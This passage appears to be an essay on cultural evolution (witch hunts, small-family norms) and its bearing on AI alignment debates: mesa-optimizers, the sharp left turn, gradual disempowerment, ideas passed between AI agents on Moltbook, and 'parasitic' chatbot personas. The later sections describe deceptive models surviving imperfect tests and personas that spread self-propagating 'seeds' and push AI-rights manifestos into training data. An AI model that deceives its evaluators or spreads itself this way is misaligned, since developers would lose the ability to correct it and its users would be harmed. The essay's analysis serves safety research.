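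A strict memetic approach counts every copy, whatever happens to the people involved. The philosopher Daniel Dennett expressed this view when he wrote that "a scholar is just a library's way of making another library". Ramsey and De Block would instead count the number of people who adopt the design. Otherwise, someone who photocopied the drawing a hundred times a day would greatly raise its fitness without affecting anyone else. Biologists similarly count foxglove plants with white flowers, not the flowers on each plant. Extra copies still matter if they lead more people to adopt the design. The T-shirt example shows that counting copies and counting people can give different results, although Henrich, Boyd and Richerson wrote in 2008 that assigning fitness to memes or to individuals is a matter of convenience.

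Counting people still doesn't give each variant a single fitness, because some ideas are easy to pick up and others are hard to abandon. Suppose people hear a slogan and a creed once a year. Each year, half of those who don't hold the slogan adopt it, and half of those who hold it drop it. Only 10 percent of those who don't hold the creed adopt it, but only 1 percent of its followers drop it.

| Years of exposure | Hold the slogan | Hold the creed |
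|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 82% |

The slogan is more successful than the creed if people hear them for only a year, but less successful if they hear them for twenty. Ramsey and De Block think cultural fitness is still meaningful despite such results, because biological fitness also depends on circumstances. Douglas firs outgrow other trees in sunny clearings but fail in deep shade, where hemlocks and spruces can still grow. Their answer is sound, but it means that a claim about the cultural fitness of celibacy should specify where and over what period it applies.

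Meme explanations can also be circular. If the only evidence that a belief is good at spreading is that it has spread, calling it a successful meme doesn't explain why it spread. Researchers need to identify what helps it spread and show that this feature has the same effect elsewhere. Few have tried, and Nettle remarks in *Hanging on to the Edges* that journals of sociology, history and anthropology are not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

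### The European witch hunts

Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, think a "meme's eye view" can explain some harmful systems of false belief, but they reject the idea that all culture consists of selfish memes. *Comment on Boudry* (2018) likewise recommends memetics as a perspective for other fields rather than as a separate science. Boudry and Hofhuis also distinguish cultural parasites from culture that lowers genetic fitness. This seems right, since contraception can leave a couple with fewer descendants while helping them live as they wish.

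Their main example is the European witch hunts, which Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) describe in detail in *'Viral' Hunts?*. Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people as supposed witches. Many persecutors believed that witches made a pact with the Devil and flew at night to gatherings called sabbats. They also thought the crime was so secret and dangerous that the usual limits on torture should not apply. Together, these beliefs enlarged hunts. Under torture, suspects named others they had supposedly seen at the sabbat, and because witches were thought to fly, the people named could live anywhere.

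Beliefs about witches seem so well suited to producing more trials that earlier scholars looked for a designer, such as clergy attacking religious rivals, elites dividing the poor, or men subordinating women. Hofhuis and Boudry report that historians have largely rejected these theories. Persecutors seem to have genuinely feared witches and rarely received their victims' property. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made accusations.

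Hofhuis and Boudry propose that selection among different versions of witchcraft beliefs produced the appearance of design. Around 1590, a witch hunt of unprecedented size took place in the region of Trier in Germany. Earlier inquisitors had usually been satisfied when a suspect named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect in Trier named 60. Hundreds of people were burned at the stake, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had presided over witch trials himself. The hunt devastated the city, but news sheets and sermons described it across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop from Trier, wrote a widely used book on how to persecute witches. Large hunts followed in cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg.

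In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who believed in the sabbat tended to imagine a modest dance nearby with only a few witches. Hunts there stayed small and attracted less attention. Beliefs that happened to cause large hunts therefore reached more people, some of whom added new details that could make the next hunt even larger.

Some people did try to spread witch hunting deliberately. The friar Heinrich Kramer published a manual, the *Hammer of Witches*, in 1487, but he barely mentioned the sabbat, and a long lull in persecutions followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he didn't realize how useful the sabbat would be to his cause. This is some evidence against deliberate design, but it doesn't show that later authors were equally unaware. Binsfeld had been involved in the Trier trials and could see what had made them grow.

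Witch hunts probably didn't spread by benefiting communities, since they tore communities apart and large hunts seldom recurred in the same place. After the 1630s, resistance to the hunts increased and they generally became milder. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this to a population becoming immune after a severe epidemic.

Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on selected examples. Large hunts left more evidence than small ones, which could make their influence look greater than it was. Hunger after bad harvests, or courts with few limits on torture, might also have produced both extreme beliefs and large hunts. A stronger test would trace which courts borrowed from which manuals and trial reports, and compare towns with similar harvests and laws to see whether belief in large sabbats spread faster than other versions of witch belief. We would also need to know whether believers left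 fewer descendants, since an accuser who escaped accusation may have lost little.

Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, consider the tendency in many small societies to blame death and bad luck on other people's hidden magic. They doubt that its benefits outweigh its harms. They also doubt that it is simply a by-product of generally useful ways of forming beliefs, which is the kind of explanation Boyd and Richerson give for harmful customs. These doubts leave room for a memetic explanation but aren't evidence for one.

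### What "pursue" can mean

Dawkins himself wrote that purpose is "only a metaphor" for both genes and memes. A belief in witches doesn't want anything. But a population's beliefs can change over time in ways that make them better at spreading, just as if someone had selected them for that purpose. This requires Darwin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success, where success includes how long people keep a variant as well as how many adopt it. Two further things must be true:

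1. New variants keep appearing.
2. The differences in success are large and consistent enough, over many rounds of learning, to outweigh chance and the changes that learners make for other reasons.

To spread at its followers' expense, a variant must also not depend too heavily on their success. Markov and Markov, in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, simulated groups whose members learn from each other. Competition between groups effectively removed parasitic memes, but selection among individuals could barely do so, because ideas spread easily within a group. If this is true of real societies, harmful customs should last longest where groups with different customs seldom replace one another.

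A norm can spread under these conditions without having developed features for spreading. The prestige of educated people may have helped "two children are enough" to spread, but it is a simple idea, and nothing about it seems to have accumulated through repeated selection. Witchcraft beliefs are a better candidate for having developed such features, because they gained several that together produced more trials and more publicity. Catholic celibacy may be another, since the Church combines it with religious teaching and the esteem of families who have children. To investigate whether selection produced this combination, historians could compare the celibate orders and sects that died out with those that lasted.

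## Culture as a third optimizer in arguments about AI goals

Selection among many versions of witchcraft beliefs may have produced ever larger hunts, even though nobody designed the beliefs to do so. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that training could likewise give AI systems goals that nobody chose. They usually cite human evolution as an example. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, yet people want food, company and success, and many now choose to have two children or none.

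Arguments about AI goals that draw on human evolution usually involve two processes, natural selection and learning in the brain. But if people have small families partly because they learn from each other to want them, culture is a third process. The implications for AI then depend on how much of the divergence between human behavior and genetic fitness is due to culture.

### Trained systems with goals of their own

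Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior line by line. They choose a measure of success, such as how well a neural network predicts the next word of a text, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this algorithm the base optimizer because it searches among possible networks.

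The network it finds may also search. A network that plays chess, for instance, might compare possible moves and pick the one most likely to lead to a win. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". The base objective is the criterion the algorithm uses to select networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to select its outputs. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective.

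The two can match throughout training and then diverge in new situations. Suppose an AI system learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, so training doesn't favor either goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system might skillfully find its way to a red chair.

In the human version, natural selection is the base optimizer and brains are mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that when someone decides not to have children, their brain may be scoring well on its own objective but poorly on selection's. They call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

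Others have scrutinized the argument anyway. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats humans as a success for natural selection because there are so many of us. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* suggests that small families may be an evolved response to wealth that still works as it always did. But the Swedish records showed that people with few children leave fewer descendants, and the argument depends only on that.

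### What culture varies and what it keeps

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

Culture fails this test because no society keeps a scored list of possible customs. Natural selection fails it too, since nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness and compares organisms against it. A learning algorithm does have such a formula, written by programmers. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue between two writers on AI, one came to doubt that evolution has a goal, because it doesn't plan ahead. That writer still thought the warning held, since a process that selected very hard for one thing had produced creatures that try to do another.

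A looser definition, which covers both natural selection and training, is that an optimizer searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some criterion. Culture can meet this definition, since people's mistakes and inventions supply new variants and the variants with higher cultural fitness persist.

This criterion depends on who teaches and whom people admire, which can change within a lifetime. Kayak builders wanted roughly the same things from a boat for eighty generations, so small improvements could add up. If what makes a norm attractive changes every twenty years, selection keeps starting over in a new direction.

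Chance also affects which customs spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in ten holds a variant that gains learners 5 percent faster than its only rival. In a village of 10 adults, a standard formula from population genetics gives the variant about a 15 percent chance of eventually taking over, hardly better than the 10 percent it would have with no advantage. Among 100 adults the chance is about 63 percent, and among 1,000 takeover is close to certain. But if those 1,000 people all learn from the same few teachers, the chance is closer to the village's. Cultural evolution can therefore be a real search process for some customs in some populations, and mostly random for others.

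### Nested, parallel or adrift

Even where culture does search, it is not obvious where to put it in the analogy. Three pictures are possible:

| Picture | How customs change | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is nested inside brains | People keep the customs that serve their own wants | Fishhooks and other tools that people can test |
| Culture is a parallel search that runs on many brains | Customs that win and hold more learners become more common, whatever they do for those learners | Religious celibacy, and perhaps beliefs about witches |
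| Culture drifts | Norms change without being tested against any steady criterion | Norms that a whole society enforces, if Hanson is right |

In the nested picture, culture is to the brain what the brain is to natural selection. One reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* proposed something similar, in which people adopted cultural values as a proxy because following them served fitness. But a base optimizer finds a mesa-optimizer by trying many candidates and keeping one that scores well, and no brain has tried many cultures. A child learns from the culture around her and only ever knows a small part of it.

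In a 2023 post, Jan Kulveit accepted natural selection and brains as a reasonable example of a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer, but thought the relationship between brains and culture was very different. Kulveit described culture as an evolutionary search that runs on many brains at once and continues when individual brains die. Another reader of the dialogue said, in machine learning terms, that genes set the brain's architecture and culture supplies much of its training data.

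The choice of picture matters for AI because only the parallel one adds an optimizer with its own criterion. If culture were nested, what people want would determine which norms spread, so the explanation for small families would lie in the brain. Drift involves no third optimizer, but it can still make behavior genetically maladaptive. A society that drifted into a two-child norm would have as few grandchildren as one that reached it through selection among norms.

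### A memetic objective

Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, working at a 2022 research program called AI Safety Camp, proposed that culture adds a third objective to the usual two. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favors the replication of genes, but people's own goals can conflict with it, as when couples use contraception.
2. Memes replicate too, and a meme can spread at the expense of genes or of the people who hold it.
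3. Human behavior therefore reflects a memetic objective as well as a genetic and a personal one.
4. AI systems absorb human culture from their training data and may develop ideas of their own, so they could acquire a memetic objective too, perhaps one that shows only after testing.

Their main example is religion, which complicates the third step. They point out that religions have often encouraged marriage and discouraged contraception, which would have raised births. A couple who want two children but have six because of their church are behaving more as natural selection would favor than if they followed their own wishes. A third optimizer can therefore pull behavior away from the base objective or, as with the Amish today, back toward it.

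The fourth step has less support. Farlow and colleagues note that AI systems reproduce the prejudices in their training data, but a system can inherit a prejudice without any selection. A memetic objective could arise only if variants competed over many rounds and won because they spread best. Such rounds might occur among systems that keep learning from one another, but they don't occur in a single network that learns once from a fixed collection of text.

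### Did culture just stop the waste?

The AI researcher Nate Soares has used the human case to warn of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks while its good behavior does not. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) answered that the sharp left turn in humans had a particular cause that AI training lacks.

When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while natural selection changes the mix of genes once, and only slightly. Pope estimates that if people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This is only a rough illustration, because an update in a brain and a shift in gene frequencies aren't measured in the same units, but the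 conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. Human abilities grew quickly because culture stopped so much learning from being lost at death. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, because they use most of their computing power to train one large network, which they keep.

Pope's point about goals bears more directly on small families. Pope argues that every child's brain learns afresh, whereas the usual story treats humans as a single system that natural selection trained in one environment and then released into another, where it misbehaved. A woman who grew up with schools and soap operas is a new training run on new data. Comparing her with an ancestor who had eight children therefore shows that different upbringings produce different desires, but not how one trained system will behave in an unfamiliar setting.

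Kulveit disputed that passing on learned behavior offered easy gains to any species that did it. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, for example when their young imitate them, so it would be odd for only humans to have made those gains. Kulveit suggested that the important event was perhaps when cultural variants began, on average, to make more than one copy of themselves, which started a second search alongside genetic evolution. Kulveit imagined a world where repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by half. Human ancestors might have had plenty of capacity to pass on such a string for a million years before anyone found it by chance.

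Pope replied that the channels other animals use are full, so they give each generation only a fixed head start. A simple calculation suggests that both of them could be partly right. Suppose each generation learns 100 new things and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The knowledge a generation inherits then settles at 100*r*/(1 − *r*), which is 100 things if *r* is 0.5, 900 if it is 0.9, and 9,900 if it is 0.99. Even if individual learning stays the same and the channel improves gradually, a small improvement when *r* is close to 1 greatly increases what each generation inherits.

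The calculation does not show what raised *r*. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, written after the reviews of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, takes Kulveit's main point to be that nobody agrees whether the cause was language, accurate imitation or new kinds of social structure. Unless we know what the change was, it is hard to say whether AI systems could go through it too.

The calculation also has no bearing on goals. A population could inherit 9,900 useful techniques and still have as many children as it can feed. Pope and Kulveit mostly argue about why human abilities began to grow so quickly, and the answer wouldn't explain the direction of cultural change. The case for culture as a source of low fertility depends on whom people learn from and which of their habits spread.

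### Values with a history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different lesson, starting with biology, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors may have predicted other people's behavior by using their own brains as a model, and felt some of what they imagined, so that they winced when someone else dropped a rock on a toe. An AI system has no toes and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it would have to learn to predict people some other way, which needn't involve wincing.

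Culture then adds more accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the belief that God made all human beings, and made them equal in the eyes of Heaven, played a real part in ending most slavery. The same belief led missionaries to seek converts abroad, which may be partly why it spread. If so, a value that many people now regard as basic owes its success partly to how well a religion spread. They conclude that "raising an AI like a child" would not work, because human culture worked by acting on human brains. A different kind of mind would have responded differently to each event, and the differences would have compounded.

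The historical example is suggestive, but many slaveholders were Christians, and because history happened only once, nobody can check whether people would have reached the same value by another route. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, saying only that human moral development looks more fragile than one would hope.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion about AI also depends on the premise that a mind with a different architecture would learn different values from the same lessons. AI systems encounter the results of human history without having to repeat it, because they train on what people wrote. If data matters more than architecture, as Pope thinks, a network trained on centuries of argument about slavery might pick up much of the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a network can learn to predict what people write about kindness without being kind. Both claims are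 plausible, and the human case can't decide between them because every human who has learned a culture had a human brain.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the comparison with brains. They think discussing large models as intelligent agents is a basic mistake, and group them with earlier ways of organizing and passing on what people know. On this view, a model is more like the school library than the pupil, so it makes little sense to ask about the model's goals. One would instead ask which human ideas it makes easier to find and copy. That is a good question, but it doesn't replace the one about goals, because companies also run these models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A system can store human culture and pursue an objective at the same time.

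### Two lessons that pull apart

If culture did cause most of the fall in births, one reassuring lesson is that the human case is weaker evidence that a trained system will, left to itself, depart from what its developers trained it for. Births would have fallen mostly because another process taught people something new, not simply because the brain's own objective went wrong when conditions changed.

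It would still be some evidence, because the two-child norm could spread only among people willing to accept it. Someone who wanted descendants as much as a thirsty person wants water would not have let a schoolteacher talk them out of it. Couples in Europe had long had the means to limit births, and no evolved desire drove them to have a large family, so culture could influence how many children they wanted.

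Animals can behave maladaptively without culture. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward street lights instead of the sea, and they do not learn this from other turtles. Kulveit therefore overstates the case in remarking that natural selection kept brains mostly aligned with fitness in every other species, which would make culture the most likely cause of human misalignment. But the turtles are poor evidence about mesa-optimizers, because by Hubinger and colleagues' definitions they are probably following a built-in response rather than searching for a way to satisfy some goal.

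Genes that helped people learn from each other spread because such learning increased reproduction on average. But it also started a selection process among customs, which spread according to how likely they were to be copied, not how much they helped people reproduce. Developers might similarly train a system to do something useful, such as keeping notes or choosing its own study material, and unintentionally start another selection process. Inspecting the network for a bad mesa-objective might not reveal the problem, since the network could have exactly the objective they wanted while the notes that survived were the ones most likely to be copied.

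Pope takes a version of this risk seriously. Pope considers two ways that AI progress might suddenly speed up, and regards systems that continually refine their own training data as the riskier one, because the feedback could move them away from human values. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, says that such systems closely resemble humans preparing lessons for their children, which is the mechanism Pope credits for the human takeoff. The two therefore agree on part of the risk, but they disagree about whether the human case should raise our estimate of the danger or whether we should judge it only from experiments on AI.

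The lessons also differ in strength. If culture explains the divergence, it removes part of an old argument about drifting goals. The argument about further processes gains only one clear example, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Who supplies the lessons, and who can correct them

AI developers choose the text a network trains on and can remove what they don't like. This gives them much more control than natural selection has, since genes don't choose a girl's schoolteacher. The advantage shrinks as collections of text get too large for anyone to read. It shrinks further when models write the text, as in a method Pope mentions where a model rewrites texts and then trains on the results. The model's own tendencies can then enter the next round of training data.

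The outer processes also differ in speed. Natural selection acts on a norm about family size only through births and deaths over generations, while the norm can change in a year. A learning algorithm adjusts a network repeatedly during training. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how far an inner learner can go before the outer process corrects it. A model that gets feedback on every answer has little slack, whereas one that picks its own data and modifies its own learning process could have a great deal. The post suggests measuring slack, perhaps by the amount of unsupervised computation between rewards.

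A commenter on the post doubts that this would settle much. People who expect trouble think even a little slack may be too much, so hearing that there is only a little would not reassure them. Their doubts are about whether developers will intervene and whether the intervention will work.

When a childhood is going badly for fitness, natural selection can't correct it and can only leave fewer copies of the genes involved. Mowshowitz points out that even this weak feedback has always limited culture, and did so better when culture changed slowly. Monastic communities, for example, stayed small. Now that culture changes faster, far more people live in cultures with low birth rates. AI developers, unlike selection, can stop a training run, look inside the network, and plan for a failure before it happens. But they can correct only the problems they notice, which are mainly those their tests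 measure.

Eicher (2026) simulated a population of AI models whose survival depended on imperfect tests. Even when test results correlated at 0.8 with a model's true value, the simulations varied in which deceptive beliefs became permanent. Letting new variants arise made it more important to keep updating the tests. Deception fell significantly without a loss of alignment only in simulations that combined improving evaluators, adaptive tests and a continuing supply of new variants.

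An invented example shows how a fixed test can fail. Suppose 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and a test passes 95 percent of the honest models but only 20 percent of the deceptive ones. The deceptive share falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. The two deceptive models that passed may have done so because of a lasting feature that the test can't detect, in which case repeating the test won't remove them. If they also score slightly better on other tasks, so that developers are 10 percent more likely to build on them each round, their share rises to about 14 percent after twenty rounds. Developers could catch them by writing a new test after the first round. Natural selection can't change its test, and it has taken more than a century to have any visible effect on the two-child family.

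## Culture that spreads between AI systems

A two-child norm can spread only if living people learn it and teach it to others, and the same has been true of religious celibacy and beliefs about witches. AI systems can now also learn ideas from text and pass them on, sometimes to other AI systems. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a post from February 2026, Jan Kulveit argues that this could remove a limit on how much harm ideas do to people:

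1. Until now, ideas have needed living people to remember and spread them.
2. An idea that kills or ruins too many of its followers therefore tends to die out. Kulveit's example is the prophecy behind the Xhosa cattle-killing.
3. AI systems can now store ideas, change them and pass them on.
4. If an idea spreads mainly between AI systems, its effect on people hardly matters to whether it spreads.
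5. Such an idea could therefore be far more harmful to people than one that depends on them.

Books are a partial exception to step 1, but a book can't revise itself or answer a reader's objections. Step 4 relies on a comparison with disease. Dogs give people rabies, but people almost never pass it on, so the virus spreads just as well if it kills them. Step 5 is limited for now because people still build the computers and supply the electricity, so an idea that killed everyone would soon stop spreading.

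Kulveit thinks a more likely danger than mass self-destruction is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on having AI systems spread them. In an invented example, every ten AI systems holding an idea pass it to twelve others. If those ten also persuade one person, who pays to run two more systems that promote it, the total rises to fourteen. A version that ruined people before they could pay would reach only twelve. Ideas that spread this way would therefore spread most if they left their human followers able to earn more money, which would partly restore the old limit on how much an idea can harm its followers.

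### Why culture has depended on people

The argument extends the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function, and that this could change as AI systems take over more of the work. Because cultures depended on people, useful customs often spread by helping the communities that held them, and communities with very harmful customs tended to lose out to others.

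Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change which ideas succeed by favoring those that AI systems can easily understand and reproduce. They also expect culture to change faster, which would give people less time to develop resistance to harmful ideas. Even in a milder scenario, human culture might flourish but lose influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever.

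The old limit did little to prevent slow harms. The practice of having small families spread entirely through human carriers, and competition between communities has not stopped it. Losing the limit would therefore matter most for ideas that do quick and severe damage. Kulveit and colleagues also count harms other than a loss of descendants. For example, someone who gives away a fortune to promote an idea may still have just as many children.

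### Replies to Kulveit

One reader of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, making them South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. This fairly corrects Kulveit's claim that the belief died with the community it destroyed. Their survival also suggests that the prophecy lost followers largely because it kept failing, and AI systems might notice a failed prophecy too. But Kulveit's argument depends only on the weaker claim that beliefs spread less when they ruin their followers.

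The same reader objected that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa carriers, so by Kulveit's reasoning they should have evolved to be incompatible with Xhosa survival. Another reader replied that such ideas should be indifferent to the Xhosa, not hostile. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion but also weakens the argument, because removing a limit on harm doesn't by itself make harm more likely. Indifference can still be dangerous when resources are scarce. For example, settlers' beliefs about their right to land spread without any Xhosa carriers, and the settlers took Xhosa land.

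A third reader complained that writing on gradual disempowerment rarely gives concrete mechanisms, and Kulveit responded with several. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, or might choose to merge with AI or live inside machines that keep them happy. AI-influenced culture might also gradually restrict people's freedom in the name of preventing harm.

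One reply to this list was that people may waste resources in such ways, but that this would not be a special crisis. In its example, one person leaves whole star systems to a digital copy that changes beyond recognition, while another fills the same space with happy people but overlooks a way to support a hundred times as many. On this view, the second person's oversight loses far more than the first person's mistake, which follows only if value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives.

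One reader raised another objection by quoting Tom Davidson, who expects people to remain wealthy consumers with strong instincts against dying, and so to reject ideas that promote human death and avoid AI systems that spread them. Kulveit answered that wealth would not protect people much, because culture helps determine what they want to do with it. The philosopher Will MacAskill, for example, helped persuade many people to devote money and careers to unselfish causes without superhuman persuasion. People have no instinct against donating comparable to their instincts against dying, so Kulveit's reply is strongest for ideas that only lead people to give away money, and Davidson's objection is strongest for ideas that lead to death.

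Another reader noted that social media already spreads ideas whether or not the people who believe them are sane or powerful. That reader thought mild versions of the threat were likely but put the chance of a catastrophic one at perhaps 10 percent, assuming people have trustworthy AI advisers. Yet another reader asked why ideas that spread well between AI systems should recruit people or benefit AI at all, since they might just be whatever language models are most likely to repeat.

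### How machines already change human culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann et al., 2023) gave an early account of how AI affects cultural variation, transmission and selection. For example, machines have added variation to the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that no expert expected. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also developed new ones that resembled neither the program's play nor earlier human play.

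Chatbots affect cultural transmission because people learn from them as they would from a teacher. Recommendation systems affect which cultural variants people see and whom they meet, but add no new variants. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) similarly describes language models and recommendation systems as products of culture that now filter and recombine it automatically.

In these examples, people still decide what to keep. Go players can also tell whether a new move helps them win, so copying moves from machines was unlikely to mislead them for long.

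In Kulveit's own examples, the spread of ideas and behavior between AI systems depended on people who found them funny or alarming enough to write about. In May 2024, Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations widely, the text entered later training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

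### Passing text from model to model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a language model play the telephone game with itself, with no people in the chain. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article containing 26 facts and other details, and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

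On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first twenty steps, after which the number stayed near nine. If every detail had been equally likely to disappear at each step, a loss that fast would have left almost none after a hundred steps. The model therefore kept some kinds of detail very reliably. Names and places tended to last, while quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt tended to disappear.

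In further experiments, texts that began with different levels of certainty, emotion and balance converged toward a moderately confident, analytical and unemotional style, much as the crooked stars in Sperber's example became more regular. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) explains that repeated transmission can amplify learners' biases, so the results may reveal more about Gemini's habits than about which ideas spread best. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that texts don't always converge when models repeatedly paraphrase or translate them, and can instead fall into cycles or keep diverging.

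The telephone experiments are good evidence that passing text between AI systems changes it in consistent ways, but weak evidence of selection. Every message had exactly one successor, so no version could leave more copies than another. The closest thing to competition occurred within texts containing several arguments, where strong arguments survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. The experiments also used only one model and one instruction. An instruction to make each message as persuasive as possible might have produced less bland text.

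Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people original and transmitted texts. Readers found the transmitted texts more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between viewpoints. Text that has passed through many AI systems can therefore persuade people while informing them less, even if nobody intended that.

### A website for AI agents

Selection would be more likely in a large group, where agents can choose among many ideas. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of AI agents developed social conventions. Moltbook, a discussion site only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and some appeared to found a religion about crustaceans.

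*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated how much of the activity on Moltbook came from the agents themselves. The agents normally became active at fixed intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person had intervened. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 15 percent posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 55 percent looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

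Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human influence, because technical faults could also cause it, and it did not correlate with other signs such as promotional language. But a 44-hour shutdown supports Li's interpretation. People had to log their agents back in afterwards, and 88 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown had irregular timing, compared with 37 percent overall.

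An idea that came from a person could still spread between agents. Li found that the characteristics of a conversation faded quickly as agents replied to one another. In threads that autonomous agents had started, the half-life was 0.72 replies, so about 38 percent of a characteristic would remain after one reply and 6 percent after three. This suggests that agents rarely sustained a theme, but it doesn't measure how accurately they copy ideas, since a reply usually responds to a post instead of repeating it.

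*MoltNet* (2026) found more signs of social learning among 148,000 agents over a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted from their assigned personalities. They also adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Some of this may reflect the people behind the accounts. By contrast, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a "thin simulacrum" of human social media, without sustained exchange. None of these studies shows that competition among agents made an idea better at spreading.

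### Chatbot personas that people spread

The best-documented cases of chatbot-written ideas that promote their own spread still involve people. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post, Adele Lopez describes chatbots that adopt mystical personas focused on spirals, consciousness and AI rights. Their users post "seeds", prompts that lead other chatbots to adopt similar personas, and "spores", which preserve the details of one persona so that it can reappear elsewhere. Some users also publish manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting them into future models' training data. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked.

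Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the personas started a project, such as spreading seeds or spores, in about 30 percent of cases. Lopez searched public posts, which would miss people who kept such conversations private, so the share among all affected users may be lower. Many of the accounts attracted few or no readers, according to Brinsa (2026) in *A Religion With No Church*.

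The personas might resemble each other without any copying, like Tooby and Cosmides's jukeboxes. Nearly all the cases began with one model, ChatGPT 4o, and their number rose sharply soon after an update in late March 2025, so many users could have received similar answers independently. Lopez is unsure whether the personas share a coherent ideology or only some themes. Seeds that work on other models are better evidence of transmission, but a person usually has to copy and paste them.

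*Persona Parasitology* applies the trade-off between harm and spread to each way these patterns travel. A persona that depends on a long relationship with one user should be fairly mild, because a user it harms badly enough to put in hospital stops talking to it. Patterns that spread through training data can be more harmful, since a manifesto remains online whatever happens to the person who posted it. When patterns pass only between AI systems, harm to people does not limit their spread.

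The post predicted that distinct strains, each suited to a different route, would appear by late 2026, and said that continued uniformity would be evidence against strong selection. In August and September 2026, Loupia and Brinsa still described the same themes of consciousness and AI rights, but reports like theirs are a poor way to detect specialized strains. Strains may also have had too little time to specialize, because companies replace models within months and can filter what the next ones learn.

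A better test would let AI agents exchange many harmless versions of an idea over a long period, with no human posts. Researchers could then give new agents the surviving versions and, for comparison, versions that had passed through equally long chains without competing. If the survivors spread faster, selection would be a likely reason. To test Kulveit's conclusion, researchers would also need to check whether the survivors were worse for the people who read them.
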